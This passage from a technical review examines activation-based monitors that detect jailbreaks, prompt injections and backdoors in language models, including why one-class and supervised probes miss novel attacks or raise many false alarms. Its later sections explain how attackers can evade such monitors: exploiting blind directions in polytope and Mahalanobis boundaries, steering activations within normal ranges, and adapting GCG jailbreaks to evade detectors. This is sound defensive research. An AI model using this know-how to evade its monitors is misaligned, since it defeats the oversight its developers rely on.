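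Adding a malicious reference to JailDAM raised its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92 on a broader test that included a type of attack held out of training. Hua and colleagues' own detectors, which use the model's activations and a learned projection, scored higher, between 0.96 and 0.99 on LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL.

The malicious reference makes detection depend on known attacks again. An attack far from every malicious dataset gets a low score even if it is also far from ordinary use. Both of Hua and colleagues' detectors failed on jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, in which each request seems harmless and the intent emerges gradually. Adding 5 to 10 examples of such attacks to the training data greatly improved detection, but this quick fix requires someone to notice the new attack first.

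False alarms also remained common, averaging between 10% and 25% across the layers and models tested. Hua and colleagues chose their thresholds to balance overall accuracy against other measures, without setting a limit on false alarms. They suggest that, because the AUROC is so high, a deployed system could use a stricter threshold and still catch most attacks, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee this.

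### A high AUROC with few detections

LoD shows a pattern similar to the earlier ten-prompt example, where one high-scoring benign prompt lowered the detection rate far more than the AUROC. One of the six jailbreaks, MML, hides a harmful request in mirrored text and a scrambled list of words. LoD's AUROC on MML was between 0.88 and 0.96 on the three models, but at a 1% false alarm rate it caught no MML attacks on any model. Some harmless inputs scored higher than the jailbreak, including a request for Python code to reproduce a figure. Averaged over all six jailbreaks, LoD caught 49%, 76% and 72% of attacks on the three models at the same false alarm rate. The test used 400 safe inputs, so a 1% rate allows only four false alarms, and a few odd requests can determine the result.

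In a larger example from computer security, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) fitted an isolation forest to harmless network traffic and tested it on six families of attack. Each connection was described by 82 numbers, such as its duration and packet sizes. The forest's average AUROC was 0.88, but with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless traffic, it caught an average of only 10.5% of the attack traffic. It caught 61% of port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open connections, but less than 2% of every other family. An autoencoder had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.90, but caught only 4.6% of the attack traffic.

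Zaro attributes the gap to the long tail of odd but harmless traffic. With false alarms limited to 1%, an attack must look stranger than 99% of harmless connections to raise an alarm. The attacks usually looked stranger than typical traffic but less strange than this tail. Four classifiers trained on the other attack families did better, catching between 23% and 76% of a family left out of their training, so at least some of the attacks could be detected from the same data.

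Network connections are not activations, and the exact rates won't carry over to language models. But an assistant open to the public also receives many rare but harmless inputs, such as poems in invented languages, pasted error logs, and half-finished sentences. A threshold's false-positive rate can also change over time, even without a new product or topic. When Zaro set thresholds on the earlier part of five days of traffic, three classifiers that should have flagged 1% of harmless connections flagged between 1.4% and 1.6% of the later ones.

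### One million requests

Suppose a deployed assistant receives a million requests, of which 100 are manipulated. On Llama 3 8B, FreqMask-KM caught about 46% of unsafe cases at a 5% false alarm rate. If it did equally well on these attacks, it would raise 46 true alarms and 49,995 false ones. About one alarm in 1,090 would be real, and checking each for one minute would take more than 800 hours.

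Novelty makes this worse. If 100,000 of the requests came from a new feature and the detector flagged 15.5% of them, as it did with the new harmless text on Llama, it would raise about 10,500 more false alarms without catching any more attacks.

For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0046%. Chen and colleagues held out about 41,000 safe examples, and only two of them would exceed a threshold that strict, which is far too few to set it reliably. The stricter threshold would also catch fewer attacks.

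A flagged request is still about nine times as likely to be manipulated as a random one, so the detector could serve as the fast first filter that Keenan and colleagues suggest for functional attribution. At 26 seconds per input, functional attribution would take about 360 hours on one high-end chip to check all 50,000 flagged requests, compared with more than 7,000 hours for the full million. But even a perfect second check could find only the 46 attacks among the flagged requests.

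An operator who gets too many alarms about harmless requests can simply loosen the threshold. Chen and colleagues warn that this also lets more unsafe inputs through, and could make the system less safe than one with a well-calibrated supervised classifier when traffic is stable. They advise against using one-class detectors as standalone replacements for supervised ones.

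## Do classifiers trained on known attacks generalize better?

The case for one-class methods depends on the assumption that supervised probes miss attacks unlike those in their training data. Chen and colleagues' probe caught far more unsafe cases than any one-class method, but its training data included the same kinds of cases. Other studies have tested probes on prompts from sources not used in training.

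### From one dataset to another

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained each probe on one harmless and one malicious dataset, using the last token's activation at the last layer. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same two datasets.

They then tested the probes on unfamiliar datasets, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on the malicious requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, but by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B detected less than 1% of the malicious requests in either dataset. The probes tended to classify anything unfamiliar as harmless, whereas a one-class method tends to flag it.

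Several controls suggest that the probes had learned surface patterns. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar datasets, so high accuracy there doesn't require an understanding of harm. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious request while keeping its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o paraphrased a sample of the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

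Phrasing may also explain the missed attacks. The malicious training sets consisted largely of questions, while the harmless training set consisted largely of instructions, as do the attacks in HarmBench and AdvBench. A probe that learned to treat questions as malicious and instructions as harmless would do well in training and then miss most of the new attacks.

Changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference. Yet three of the models were right at least 96% of the time when asked directly whether a prompt was safe, so the probes missed information that the models had. However, each probe was trained on only one malicious dataset, and a developer would normally use more.

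### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used much broader training data, with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and ordinary text. The usual test splits such a pool at random, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the researcher trains a probe on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

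On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Across four models, the drop was between 0.080 and 0.165. This is much milder than the collapse Wang and colleagues found. The difference suggests that varied training data help, although AUROC doesn't measure errors from a badly placed threshold.

Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so with random splits a probe could succeed by identifying which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier did this from the prompt's activation with 89% accuracy. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a similar effect in a probe that separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, but also separated two harmless collections from each other with an AUROC of 0.79.

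Fomin tried removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, but accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, probably because those directions also carry information about attacks. Six other standard remedies changed accuracy by one point at most.

Results varied widely between datasets. The Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, where injections are hidden in software tools' responses, but only 43% of those in HarmBench. On Qwen 3.5 2B, the probe caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

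Fomin also left out whole categories of attack. The Llama probe caught 45% of plain harmful requests when trained without any, compared with 71% when only one of the two datasets of such requests was left out. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, removing the rest of the category changed accuracy by about one point. Training on other jailbreaks therefore barely helped the probe recognize jailbreaks from a new source.

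### The same conversation without the attack

Holding out a dataset from training doesn't expose a shortcut that is present in every dataset. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports such a shortcut in tests of AI agents that read emails, files and web pages. These tests usually compare the moment after an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same conversation, which also differ in position and amount of text. A classifier that used only seven numbers describing position and length reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, without access to the model or the words.

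Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with its clean twin, the same moment in the same task without the injection. For example, a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the agent opens the file. In the attacked version, the file contains the bill and an instruction to send money to someone else's account, while in the clean twin it contains only the bill.

Across six models, the median AUROC of standard probes fell from 0.99 in the usual test to 0.87 against clean twins. At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins. They also flagged 98% of look-alikes, which use the injection's formatting around a harmless notice, such as one saying that a meeting has moved.

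Adding clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as harmless examples largely solved the problem in familiar applications. The median AUROC against twins rose to 0.98, and the probes flagged 17% of twins and 11% of look-alikes. With a threshold chosen to flag 1% of normal tool outputs, they caught 95% of the injections that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probes. Most of the increase from 79% to 95% came from using a different classifier, which caught 91% even with the original training data.

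In applications absent from training, the new probe's false alarms stayed low, at 6% of twins and 10% of look-alikes, but it detected attacks less reliably. Its median AUROC was 0.92, barely above the standard probes' 0.90. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of twins, it caught 96% of attacks on Qwen3 8B but only 31% on Qwen3.5 9B.

The choice of threshold determined which probes caught more successful attacks. With a threshold set on the training applications, the new probes caught 82% and the standard ones 80%. With a threshold set on the new application's own normal traffic, the new probes caught 74% and the standard ones 87%.

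### Where supervised probes do transfer

Some probes generalize well to text from new sources. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a linear probe on 10,000 clean passages and 10,000 passages with an inserted instruction, drawn from one instruction dataset and Wikipedia. On other benchmarks, the probe flagged an average of 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of injections.

PIShield probably transfers well because it looks for instructions in text that should contain only data, a feature most injections share. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore also flag documents that legitimately contain instructions. Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes had this weakness, flagging a median of 90% of harmless instructions meant for human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

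PIShield did much worse when retested in *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) with a threshold chosen to flag at most 0.1% of benign validation examples. It flagged every benign test input, while missing no injections and 3% of jailbreaks. The benign texts came from Zou and colleagues' own benchmarks, so the difference probably comes from how the two teams set up the detector or formatted the prompts.

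*BASIS* (2026) gives another favourable result. A probe trained on any one of six types of injection ranked the other five almost perfectly. But all six types came from one benchmark and the test used one model, so the test covered new attack wording but no new source of attacks.

A probe can also fail on new inputs because of how it combines information across tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data contained no long prompts and no examples from the test's collection of known jailbreaks. The table shows the share of attacks that two of the probes missed.

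| Attack | Average over all tokens | Highest average over any 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 14% | 9% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99% | 3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70% | 2% |
| Requests spread over several turns | 63% | 26% |

Averaging over a prompt of hundreds of thousands of tokens dilutes a short malicious request, much as unrelated directions dilute a shift in the Mahalanobis distance. The second probe avoids this by weighting the tokens within each short window and keeping the highest result. It also raised slightly fewer false alarms on ordinary short requests (0.7% versus 1.05%). Its weakest result in the table is for attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included such attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both a better design and varied training data.

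### Comparing the two families

Supervised probes often miss attacks from new sources, but one-class methods don't necessarily catch them. Both methods can miss an attack that resembles ordinary text.

The two families differ more clearly on harmless text. One-class methods have more trouble with ordinary text from a new source. Chen and colleagues' FreqMask-KM flagged 12% to 92% of such text, depending on the model, while Fomin's Llama probe flagged between 0.4% and 17% of each harmless dataset left out of training. Supervised probes' false alarms come mainly from harmless text that shares the phrasing or format of known attacks. One-class methods aren't trained on attacks, so they can't confuse the two, but they may still flag this kind of text if it is rare in the benign data.

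Studies of network traffic have produced conflicting results. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (2025) reports that a one-class SVM held up better on new attacks than two supervised neural networks. Zaro, using a corrected version of the same dataset, found that supervised classifiers did better on average than anomaly detectors. But one of Zaro's neural networks detected 88% of the traffic from an unseen botnet in one training run and none in four others that differed only in their random seed.

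A fair comparison tests every detector on the same held-out attacks and unfamiliar harmless text, at the same false alarm rate. Fomin compared the Llama probe with Latent Prototype Moderation (LPM), which checks whether an activation is closer to benign or malicious averages in Mahalanobis distance. On the same held-out datasets, the probe was more accurate overall (81.8% versus 76.0%), but it also flagged 6.8% of the prompts in the purely harmless datasets, while LPM flagged about 3.1%.

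Fomin also gives the probe's detection rates at a stricter threshold that flags 3.0% of those prompts. Averaging LPM's results over the datasets in each category allows a comparison at nearly equal false alarm rates:

| Attack | Probe, 6.8% false alarms | Probe, 3.0% | LPM, about 3.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 70% | 64% | 70% |
| Jailbreaks | 71% | 56% | about 65% |
| Injections in emails, code and tables | 67% | 60% | about 33% |
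| Injections in tool responses | 99% | 88% | 100% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 79% | 54% | 84% |

The approximate figures for LPM include a few harmless prompts. At nearly equal false alarm rates, LPM does better in four of the five categories, although the probe still does much better on injections in emails, code and tables. LPM uses malicious examples, so this result doesn't show how a one-class method would do. Testing that would require fitting a one-class method to the same benign datasets with the same limit on false alarms.

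The limit on false positives should also be realistic for a monitor that handles mostly harmless traffic. When Fomin allowed the probe to flag only 0.4% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 12% to 46% of attacks, depending on the category.

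## Can detection of unseen manipulation be guaranteed?

Tests on held-out attacks measure only how a detector handles attacks that someone has already written. A guarantee would have to cover every possible manipulation, and a short proof shows that no such guarantee can exist.

### No region works against everything

Let P be the distribution of benign activations and A the region the detector classifies as benign, with the threshold set so that P(A) = 0.95. If a manipulation produces activations with distribution Q, the detector flags a fraction 1 − Q(A) of them.

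If all of a manipulation's activations fall inside A, then Q(A) = 1 and the detector flags none of them. Such a Q always exists, since we can take the benign distribution and discard the 5% that lies outside A. If Q is identical to P, the detector flags 1 − P(A) = 5% of the manipulated activations, the same share as for benign ones. This argument holds however the designer chose A, so a more flexible boundary or more benign data can't guarantee detection.

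*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that even a detector with perfect knowledge of P does no better than chance against at least one Q that differs from P. Out-of-distribution detection means spotting inputs unlike the training data. In the paper's example, benign points follow a two-dimensional Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. An altered distribution keeps each point's distance from the mean but moves the point onto a diagonal line. The two distributions look clearly different when plotted, but the Gaussian density depends only on distance from the mean, so the scores have the same distribution in both cases and the AUROC is 0.5. Flagging unusually high densities as well as low ones doesn't help, because that test uses the same distances.

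The proof assumes that the score gives the same value to many different activations, as any distance does. It also applies to detectors that judge one input at a time. A test on a batch of inputs could reveal that all the points lie on a line, but no test could detect a Q identical to P.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also show that perfect detection is impossible whenever some manipulated activations fall where benign ones can occur. This overlap is why even the probe that was given the shift's direction missed some cases in the earlier Gaussian calculation.

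With this kind of overlap, a worse model of the benign data can give better detection. One experiment used a pretrained image generator as the source of normal images, so the exact density was known. Scoring by that density separated the generator's images from photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of 0.96. A second generator, trained briefly on 40,000 images from the first, modelled them less accurately but reached 0.98.

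### The smallest region, and in which coordinates

The standard choice for a designer who knows nothing about Q is the smallest region that holds the required share of benign data. This region consists of all points where the benign density p exceeds some level λ.

This region, A = {p > λ}, is the smallest that holds its benign share. For any other region B with the same share, the part of A outside B and the part of B outside A hold equal benign shares, say m. The density is above λ in the first part, so that part's volume is less than m/λ. The density is at most λ in the second part, so that part's volume is at least m/λ, which makes A smaller than B.

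If manipulated activations are spread evenly over a large part of the space, the best choice is the smallest region that contains a given share of normal activations, similar to SVDD's smallest ball. If normal activations are Gaussian, this region is the Mahalanobis ellipsoid. When manipulated activations have a known density q and normal activations have density p, the best detector flags activations with the lowest ratio p/q. If q is uniform, these are the activations with the lowest p.

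In high dimension, the uniform assumption can understate how useful a tighter boundary is. In the whitened example with 4,096 dimensions, excluding the nearly empty space within 60 of the mean would remove less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the ellipsoid's volume. This would make practically no difference against uniformly spread manipulation, but it could catch every attack from a tight cluster near the mean.

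The smallest region also depends on the coordinates. Suppose a detector uses one number x between 0 and 1, and its benign density is 2x, so higher values are more common. The smallest region holding 95% of the benign data is x > 0.22, so the detector flags the lowest values. If the designer records z = x⁴ instead, no information is lost, because x can be recovered exactly from z. But the benign density of z is 1/(2√z), which is highest near zero, so the smallest region is z < 0.90, or x < 0.97. The detector now flags the highest values of x instead of the lowest. With z = x², the density is constant, so every region holding 95% of the data has the same size.

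Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this is a general problem. When a map f changes the coordinates, the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of f's derivatives and its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. If the benign density is positive everywhere on a convex space, a designer can choose an invertible f that gives the points almost any density ranking. In two or more dimensions, an invertible map can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Converting the benign data to a standard Gaussian therefore doesn't settle which points are anomalous.

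Linear changes don't affect which region is smallest, because they scale all volumes by the same factor. But the layers of a language model are nonlinear, so the smallest region at layer 16 needn't correspond to the smallest region at layer 20, even if no information is lost between them. How much this matters in practice is less clear, since EleutherAI's normalizing flow, a nonlinear invertible map, barely changed the Mahalanobis distance's results.

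The two papers disagree about how far the problem extends. Zhang, Goldstein and Ganganath note that a point with zero benign density has zero density in any coordinates, so no invertible map can make it look more normal than benign data. They think it reasonable to assume that unrelated image collections don't overlap. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight noise makes every density positive, and recommend explicitly stating the expected density of anomalies, q. The ratio of the benign density p to q then stays the same in all coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. But a developer who can write down q already knows a good deal about the attack.

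### When can a detector learn from benign data alone?

No detector works against every manipulation, but detection may be learnable under some restrictions. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines success for a learner that trains only on normal data and doesn't know what share α of future inputs will be anomalous. As the training set grows, the learner's average error must approach the lowest achievable by any detector in its class, at a single rate that holds for every permitted pair of normal and anomalous distributions.

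This already creates a problem when the distributions overlap. Suppose 10% of benign activations and 40% of manipulated ones fall in a shared region, and the rest are easy to tell apart. If a fraction α of inputs is manipulated, accepting the shared region gives an average error of 0.4α, while flagging it gives 0.1(1 − α). Accepting is better when α is below 20%, and flagging is better when it is above. The benign training data are the same in both cases, so they can't determine which choice is better.

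Fang and colleagues prove a general impossibility result. If every pair of normal and anomalous distributions is permitted, no class containing more than one way of dividing inputs into normal and anomalous is learnable. For a one-class detector built from a standard neural network, learning is impossible if even one permitted pair overlaps.

Even without overlap, learning can be impossible. This happens when a class of detectors can flag any given point, includes detectors that accept infinitely many points, and has a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that its detectors can label in every possible way). Learning would require the class to contain a detector for every possible division of points into normal and anomalous, which a finite VC dimension rules out. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, a finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible. *On the Learnability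 of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so choosing a measure without a threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

Their positive results need stronger assumptions:

- With no overlap, a suitable standard neural network can learn if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This is technically true of prompts with a limited length, but it helps little. A detector that accepts only prompts it has seen before will eventually stop raising false alarms, but with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are more than 10¹⁰² prompts of 20 tokens.
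- If there are only finitely many possible normal distributions, learning requires that for each one a single detector be nearly optimal both on normal data and against every permitted kind of anomaly.
- Learning is also possible if some detector in a class of limited complexity makes no errors, and an equal mix of normal and anomalous data has a density within fixed limits. Anomalies then can't concentrate in a tiny region, as copies of one jailbreak would.
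- If a minimum gap separates anomalies from normal data in a bounded space, a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds with enough data. Concentration of measure makes "enough" very demanding, because even the nearest stored example can be far from a new benign activation.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion by relaxing the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires error to fall at one rate in all cases as data increases. Non-uniform learnability drops this requirement, and several of the negative results then become positive. Detection may therefore succeed with enough data, but a developer may be unable to calculate in advance how much is enough.

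The theorem that Chen and colleagues prove doesn't conflict with any of this, because it guarantees nothing about attacks.

### Must changed behaviour leave a trace?

These theorems allow manipulated activations to be distributed in any way, but a real manipulation also has to change the model's output. If two runs of the same model have identical activations for every token at some layer, the remaining layers produce identical probabilities for the next token. A manipulation that changes those probabilities must therefore change the activations of at least one token at that layer.

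Suppose a manipulation makes a model give a certain kind of answer 90% of the time, while benign prompts do so 0.1% of the time. Someone with all the activations at one layer could run the remaining layers and look for that kind of answer, which would catch 90% of the manipulated cases with 0.1% false alarms. The activations must therefore differ enough to allow detection at least this good. This is the best argument for monitoring activations, and it shows that Q cannot be identical to P when manipulation changes how often the model gives some kind of answer.

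However, the argument is about the complete set of activations at a layer, while most detectors read only the last token's. Suppose that at layer 10, an injected instruction changes the activation of token 5 but not that of token 20, the last token. At layer 11, the model can copy information from token 5 to token 20 and change the answer. A monitor that reads only token 20 at layer 10 would detect nothing unusual. Similarly, if an attacker edits the weights of layer 20, the prompt's activations at layer 16 do not change.

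The argument also relies on a change from the activations that the same prompt would otherwise have produced, whereas a one-class detector compares activations with those of other prompts. Suppose a model refuses when one coordinate is below zero and complies when it is above, and that this coordinate has a benign mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Moving it from −1 to +1 turns a refusal into compliance. If the coordinate is uncorrelated with the others, it contributes 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance both before and after the move, so the score doesn't change. The new activation produces the wrong behaviour for this prompt but would be ordinary for another.

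### Steering inside a normal range

An experiment on steering, which adds a vector v to a model's activations as it runs, suggests that this can happen in real models. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests a version in which v is the difference between the average activations of prompts that do and don't lead to a target behaviour. Adding too little of v has no effect, while adding too much can produce gibberish.

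Their method, IDS, chooses the amount, α, separately for each layer and token. It first reduces the activations to the main directions that hold 40% of their variance. It then finds the largest α that keeps the Mahalanobis distance from a + αv to the prompts with the target behaviour within the 95th percentile of those prompts' own distances.

In two whitened dimensions, for example, the 95th percentile of a Gaussian is a circle of radius 2.45. An activation at (−3, 1) with steering direction (1, 0) can move up to 5.23, to (2.23, 1) on the edge of the circle. An activation at (−3, 3) never enters the circle, however far it moves in that direction. IDS then moves it to the point on its path nearest the circle, (0, 3), which is still outside.

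Vogels and colleagues tested IDS on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. When the models wrote full answers in the refusal test, IDS corrected a net 63% to 99% of the answers that had lacked the target behaviour. In one case it led Gemma 2 2B to help a user mislead a doctor to obtain a prescription stimulant. In a hallucination test, the net correction was only 0% to 43%. A rival method without the distance limit often produced garbled text in the refusal test and corrected only 1% of answers on one model. Staying near normal activations can therefore make a manipulation more effective as well as less conspicuous, although adding a fixed, moderate amount of the vector worked about as well in the refusal test.

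This is evidence that a large change in behaviour can fit within ordinary variation, but it doesn't show that IDS would evade a monitor. The region describes prompts with the target behaviour, which may differ from benign traffic in general. The limit ignores the directions that account for the other 60% of the variance, and some activations end up outside the region anyway. Vogels and colleagues also didn't run a detector on the steered activations.

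### A guarantee for some backdoors

Guarantees are possible when the attacker's options are limited in the right way. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this with a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
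3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can inspect the function and see its answers on random inputs, but never sees a known backdoor. If there is no limit on computing time, the highest probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

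max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions and Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The winning method takes a random sample of inputs with the function's answers and uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer on the suspect input. It repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

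Suppose d is 100 and ε is one in a million. With samples of about 10,000 inputs, the learning algorithm makes errors at most 1% of the time on average, and a sample has at most a 1% chance of including an input that the backdoor altered. So on average, at most 2% of the predictions about a trigger are wrong. The majority prediction can be wrong only if at least half of the predictions are wrong, which happens at most 4% of the time.

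The random trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which of two answers was the original. Christiano and colleagues give an example with d equal to 1 in which the defender does no better than random guessing.

Limits on computing time weaken the guarantee. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, that class has an efficient defence. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly distributed inputs, defence takes no longer than evaluating one tree. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can disguise a backdoor in a general computer circuit so well that no efficient defence works.

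The result doesn't transfer easily to language models. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least comparable to its number of weights, so for a model with 8 billion parameters the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change the output on far fewer than one input in 8 billion. A trigger as common as the name Bob changes the output on many more inputs than that. Jailbreaks don't change the function, so the game doesn't cover them. The winning defence also doesn't draw a boundary around activations, so its guarantee doesn't support one-class methods.

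### What a guarantee would have to assume

A developer can guarantee the average false alarm rate without knowing anything about attacks, assuming only that new benign inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones. If the threshold is the 50th highest of 999 held-out scores, a new benign input has a 5% chance of exceeding it, whatever the shape of the boundary.

A guaranteed detection rate for a boundary around activations would need further assumptions:

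- **Complete readings.** The detector reads every activation through which the manipulation can affect the answer, and nobody has changed the weights after the monitored layer. Reading all tokens at a late layer would help with both, but it would also increase the number of dimensions.
- **A gap.** Manipulated activations stay at least a known distance from all benign ones, in coordinates chosen beforehand. An assumption about how manipulated activations are spread could replace the gap, but would usually guarantee only a certain detection rate.
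- **Enough benign data.** The examples cover ordinary use closely enough, and the boundary is flexible enough, to exclude everything beyond the gap without rejecting new benign inputs.

Once the size of the gap is known, benign data can help a developer check the last of these. But benign data can't show that the gap exists. Whether it exists depends on manipulations nobody has seen, some of which may work by producing activations that are normal for a different prompt.

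## Can an attacker who knows the boundary stay inside it?

Most published detection rates don't cover adaptive attackers, who know the detector and design their attacks to evade it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals, tests only published jailbreaks and excludes adaptive attackers.

### The room inside each region

Each facet of a polytope limits one weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, so K facets limit K sums. If activations have d dimensions, there are at least d − K independent directions in which an activation can move any distance without changing these sums or getting closer to a facet. With 50 facets and 4,096 dimensions, there are at least 4,046 such directions.

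Chen, As and Krause tested the Safety Polytope (SaP) with between 1 and 60 facets, on models whose activations contain up to 4,096 numbers. Many of the facets were rarely violated by training examples, so fewer were effectively used. SaP applies its facets to features from an encoder, a linear layer that sets negative results to zero, so the directions that leave every facet's value unchanged differ from one activation to another. But around almost any activation of d numbers, K facets still leave at least d − K such directions, until some feature switches on or off.

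A Mahalanobis threshold has no such blind directions, but it limits only the total deviation. In the whitened Gaussian example with 4,096 dimensions, a typical benign activation has a squared distance of about 4,096 from the mean. If an attacker could shrink an activation's deviations by 5% in every direction but one, the squared distance would fall by about 400, leaving room for a shift of 20 standard deviations in the remaining direction. The total would still equal the benign average, so even a much stricter threshold would miss the shift.

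Separate limits of about 4.4 standard deviations on each of the 4,096 coordinates would together flag 5% of benign activations, and they would catch a shift of 20 standard deviations along one coordinate. But a shift of the same total size spread evenly over all the coordinates would move each one by only 0.3 standard deviations.

These calculations show how much room a region contains, but an attacker may be able to reach only part of it. For someone who controls only the prompt, many points in the region may be out of reach because no prompt would produce them. Someone who can edit activations directly has much more freedom. In either case, the attacker needs a point in the region where the model misbehaves.

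### Broader regions leave more room

The range of benign examples matters as well as the shape of the boundary. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in image classifiers with backdoors. An earlier detector, TED, works much like MTK. At each layer, it ranks an image's neighbours and records the position of the nearest one from the model's predicted class. It then fits one boundary to clean images of all classes.

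Mo and colleagues argue that a single boundary for all classes makes "normal" too broad, because a manipulated image can pass by resembling the normal pattern of any class. TED-LaST fits a separate boundary for each class. On small photographs in ten classes, this raised the F1 score from 0.69 to 0.94 against one backdoor designed to blend in with clean images, and from 0.79 to 0.93 against another. On traffic signs, the scores rose from 0.95 to 0.97 and from 0.60 to 0.98, respectively.

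TED-LaST also gives more weight to layers that separate the classes well, so narrower boundaries may explain only part of the gain. These backdoors target detectors in general, so the test doesn't show how well TED-LaST would work against an attacker who had studied it. Still, the argument supports fitting separate boundaries to different kinds of request in a language model, if each kind has enough examples.

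### Jailbreaks already move towards benign activations

Some attacks move activations part of the way toward the normal region, even though they weren't designed to. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the last-token activations of more than 32,000 benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts on Vicuna 7B, using jailbreaks from seven methods.

Harmful prompts that the model refused formed a cluster. Successful jailbreaks moved out of it, starting in the lowest layers. In the middle layers they came closer to benign prompts, and in the deepest layers some moved back into the harmful region. Fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations fell inside that region.

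A jailbreak can leave the harmful region without entering the benign one. Gao and colleagues drew their boundary around harmful prompts, not benign ones, and report little overlap between jailbreaks and the harmful cluster. An earlier study, with 60 prompts of each type, placed jailbreaks close to benign prompts. When Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 500 of each, the jailbreaks separated from both the harmful and the benign prompts. Most of this evidence comes from two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances. If the gap between jailbreaks and benign prompts is real, a one-class detector can use it, but these attackers weren't trying to close it.

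### What happened when attackers tried

Zhang and colleagues tested attackers who tried to evade detection with full access to the model and the detector. They adapted the GCG jailbreak to each detector and set the thresholds to flag about 5% of benign prompts. The table shows how many attacks each detector caught, and an estimate of how many attempts both jailbroke the model and escaped detection.

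| Detector | Llama 2 7B: caught | Llama 2 7B: succeeded and escaped | Vicuna 7B: caught | Vicuna 7B: succeeded and escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

SaP caught 73% of ordinary GCG attacks but none of the adapted ones on either model. Zhang and colleagues say this is because an activation in a high-dimensional space can still vary after it satisfies every facet's condition. MTK caught 95% of ordinary GCG attacks, and its detection rate also fell against the adapted ones, but much less.

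Zhang and colleagues calculated the "succeeded and escaped" figures by multiplying the share of attempts that jailbroke the model by the share that the detector missed, rather than counting the attempts that did both. This assumes that jailbreaking the model and escaping detection are unrelated. On Llama 2, 72% of attempts jailbroke the model, and MTK missed 24% of attacks. If both figures cover all attempts, the true share that did both could be anything from 0% to 24%.

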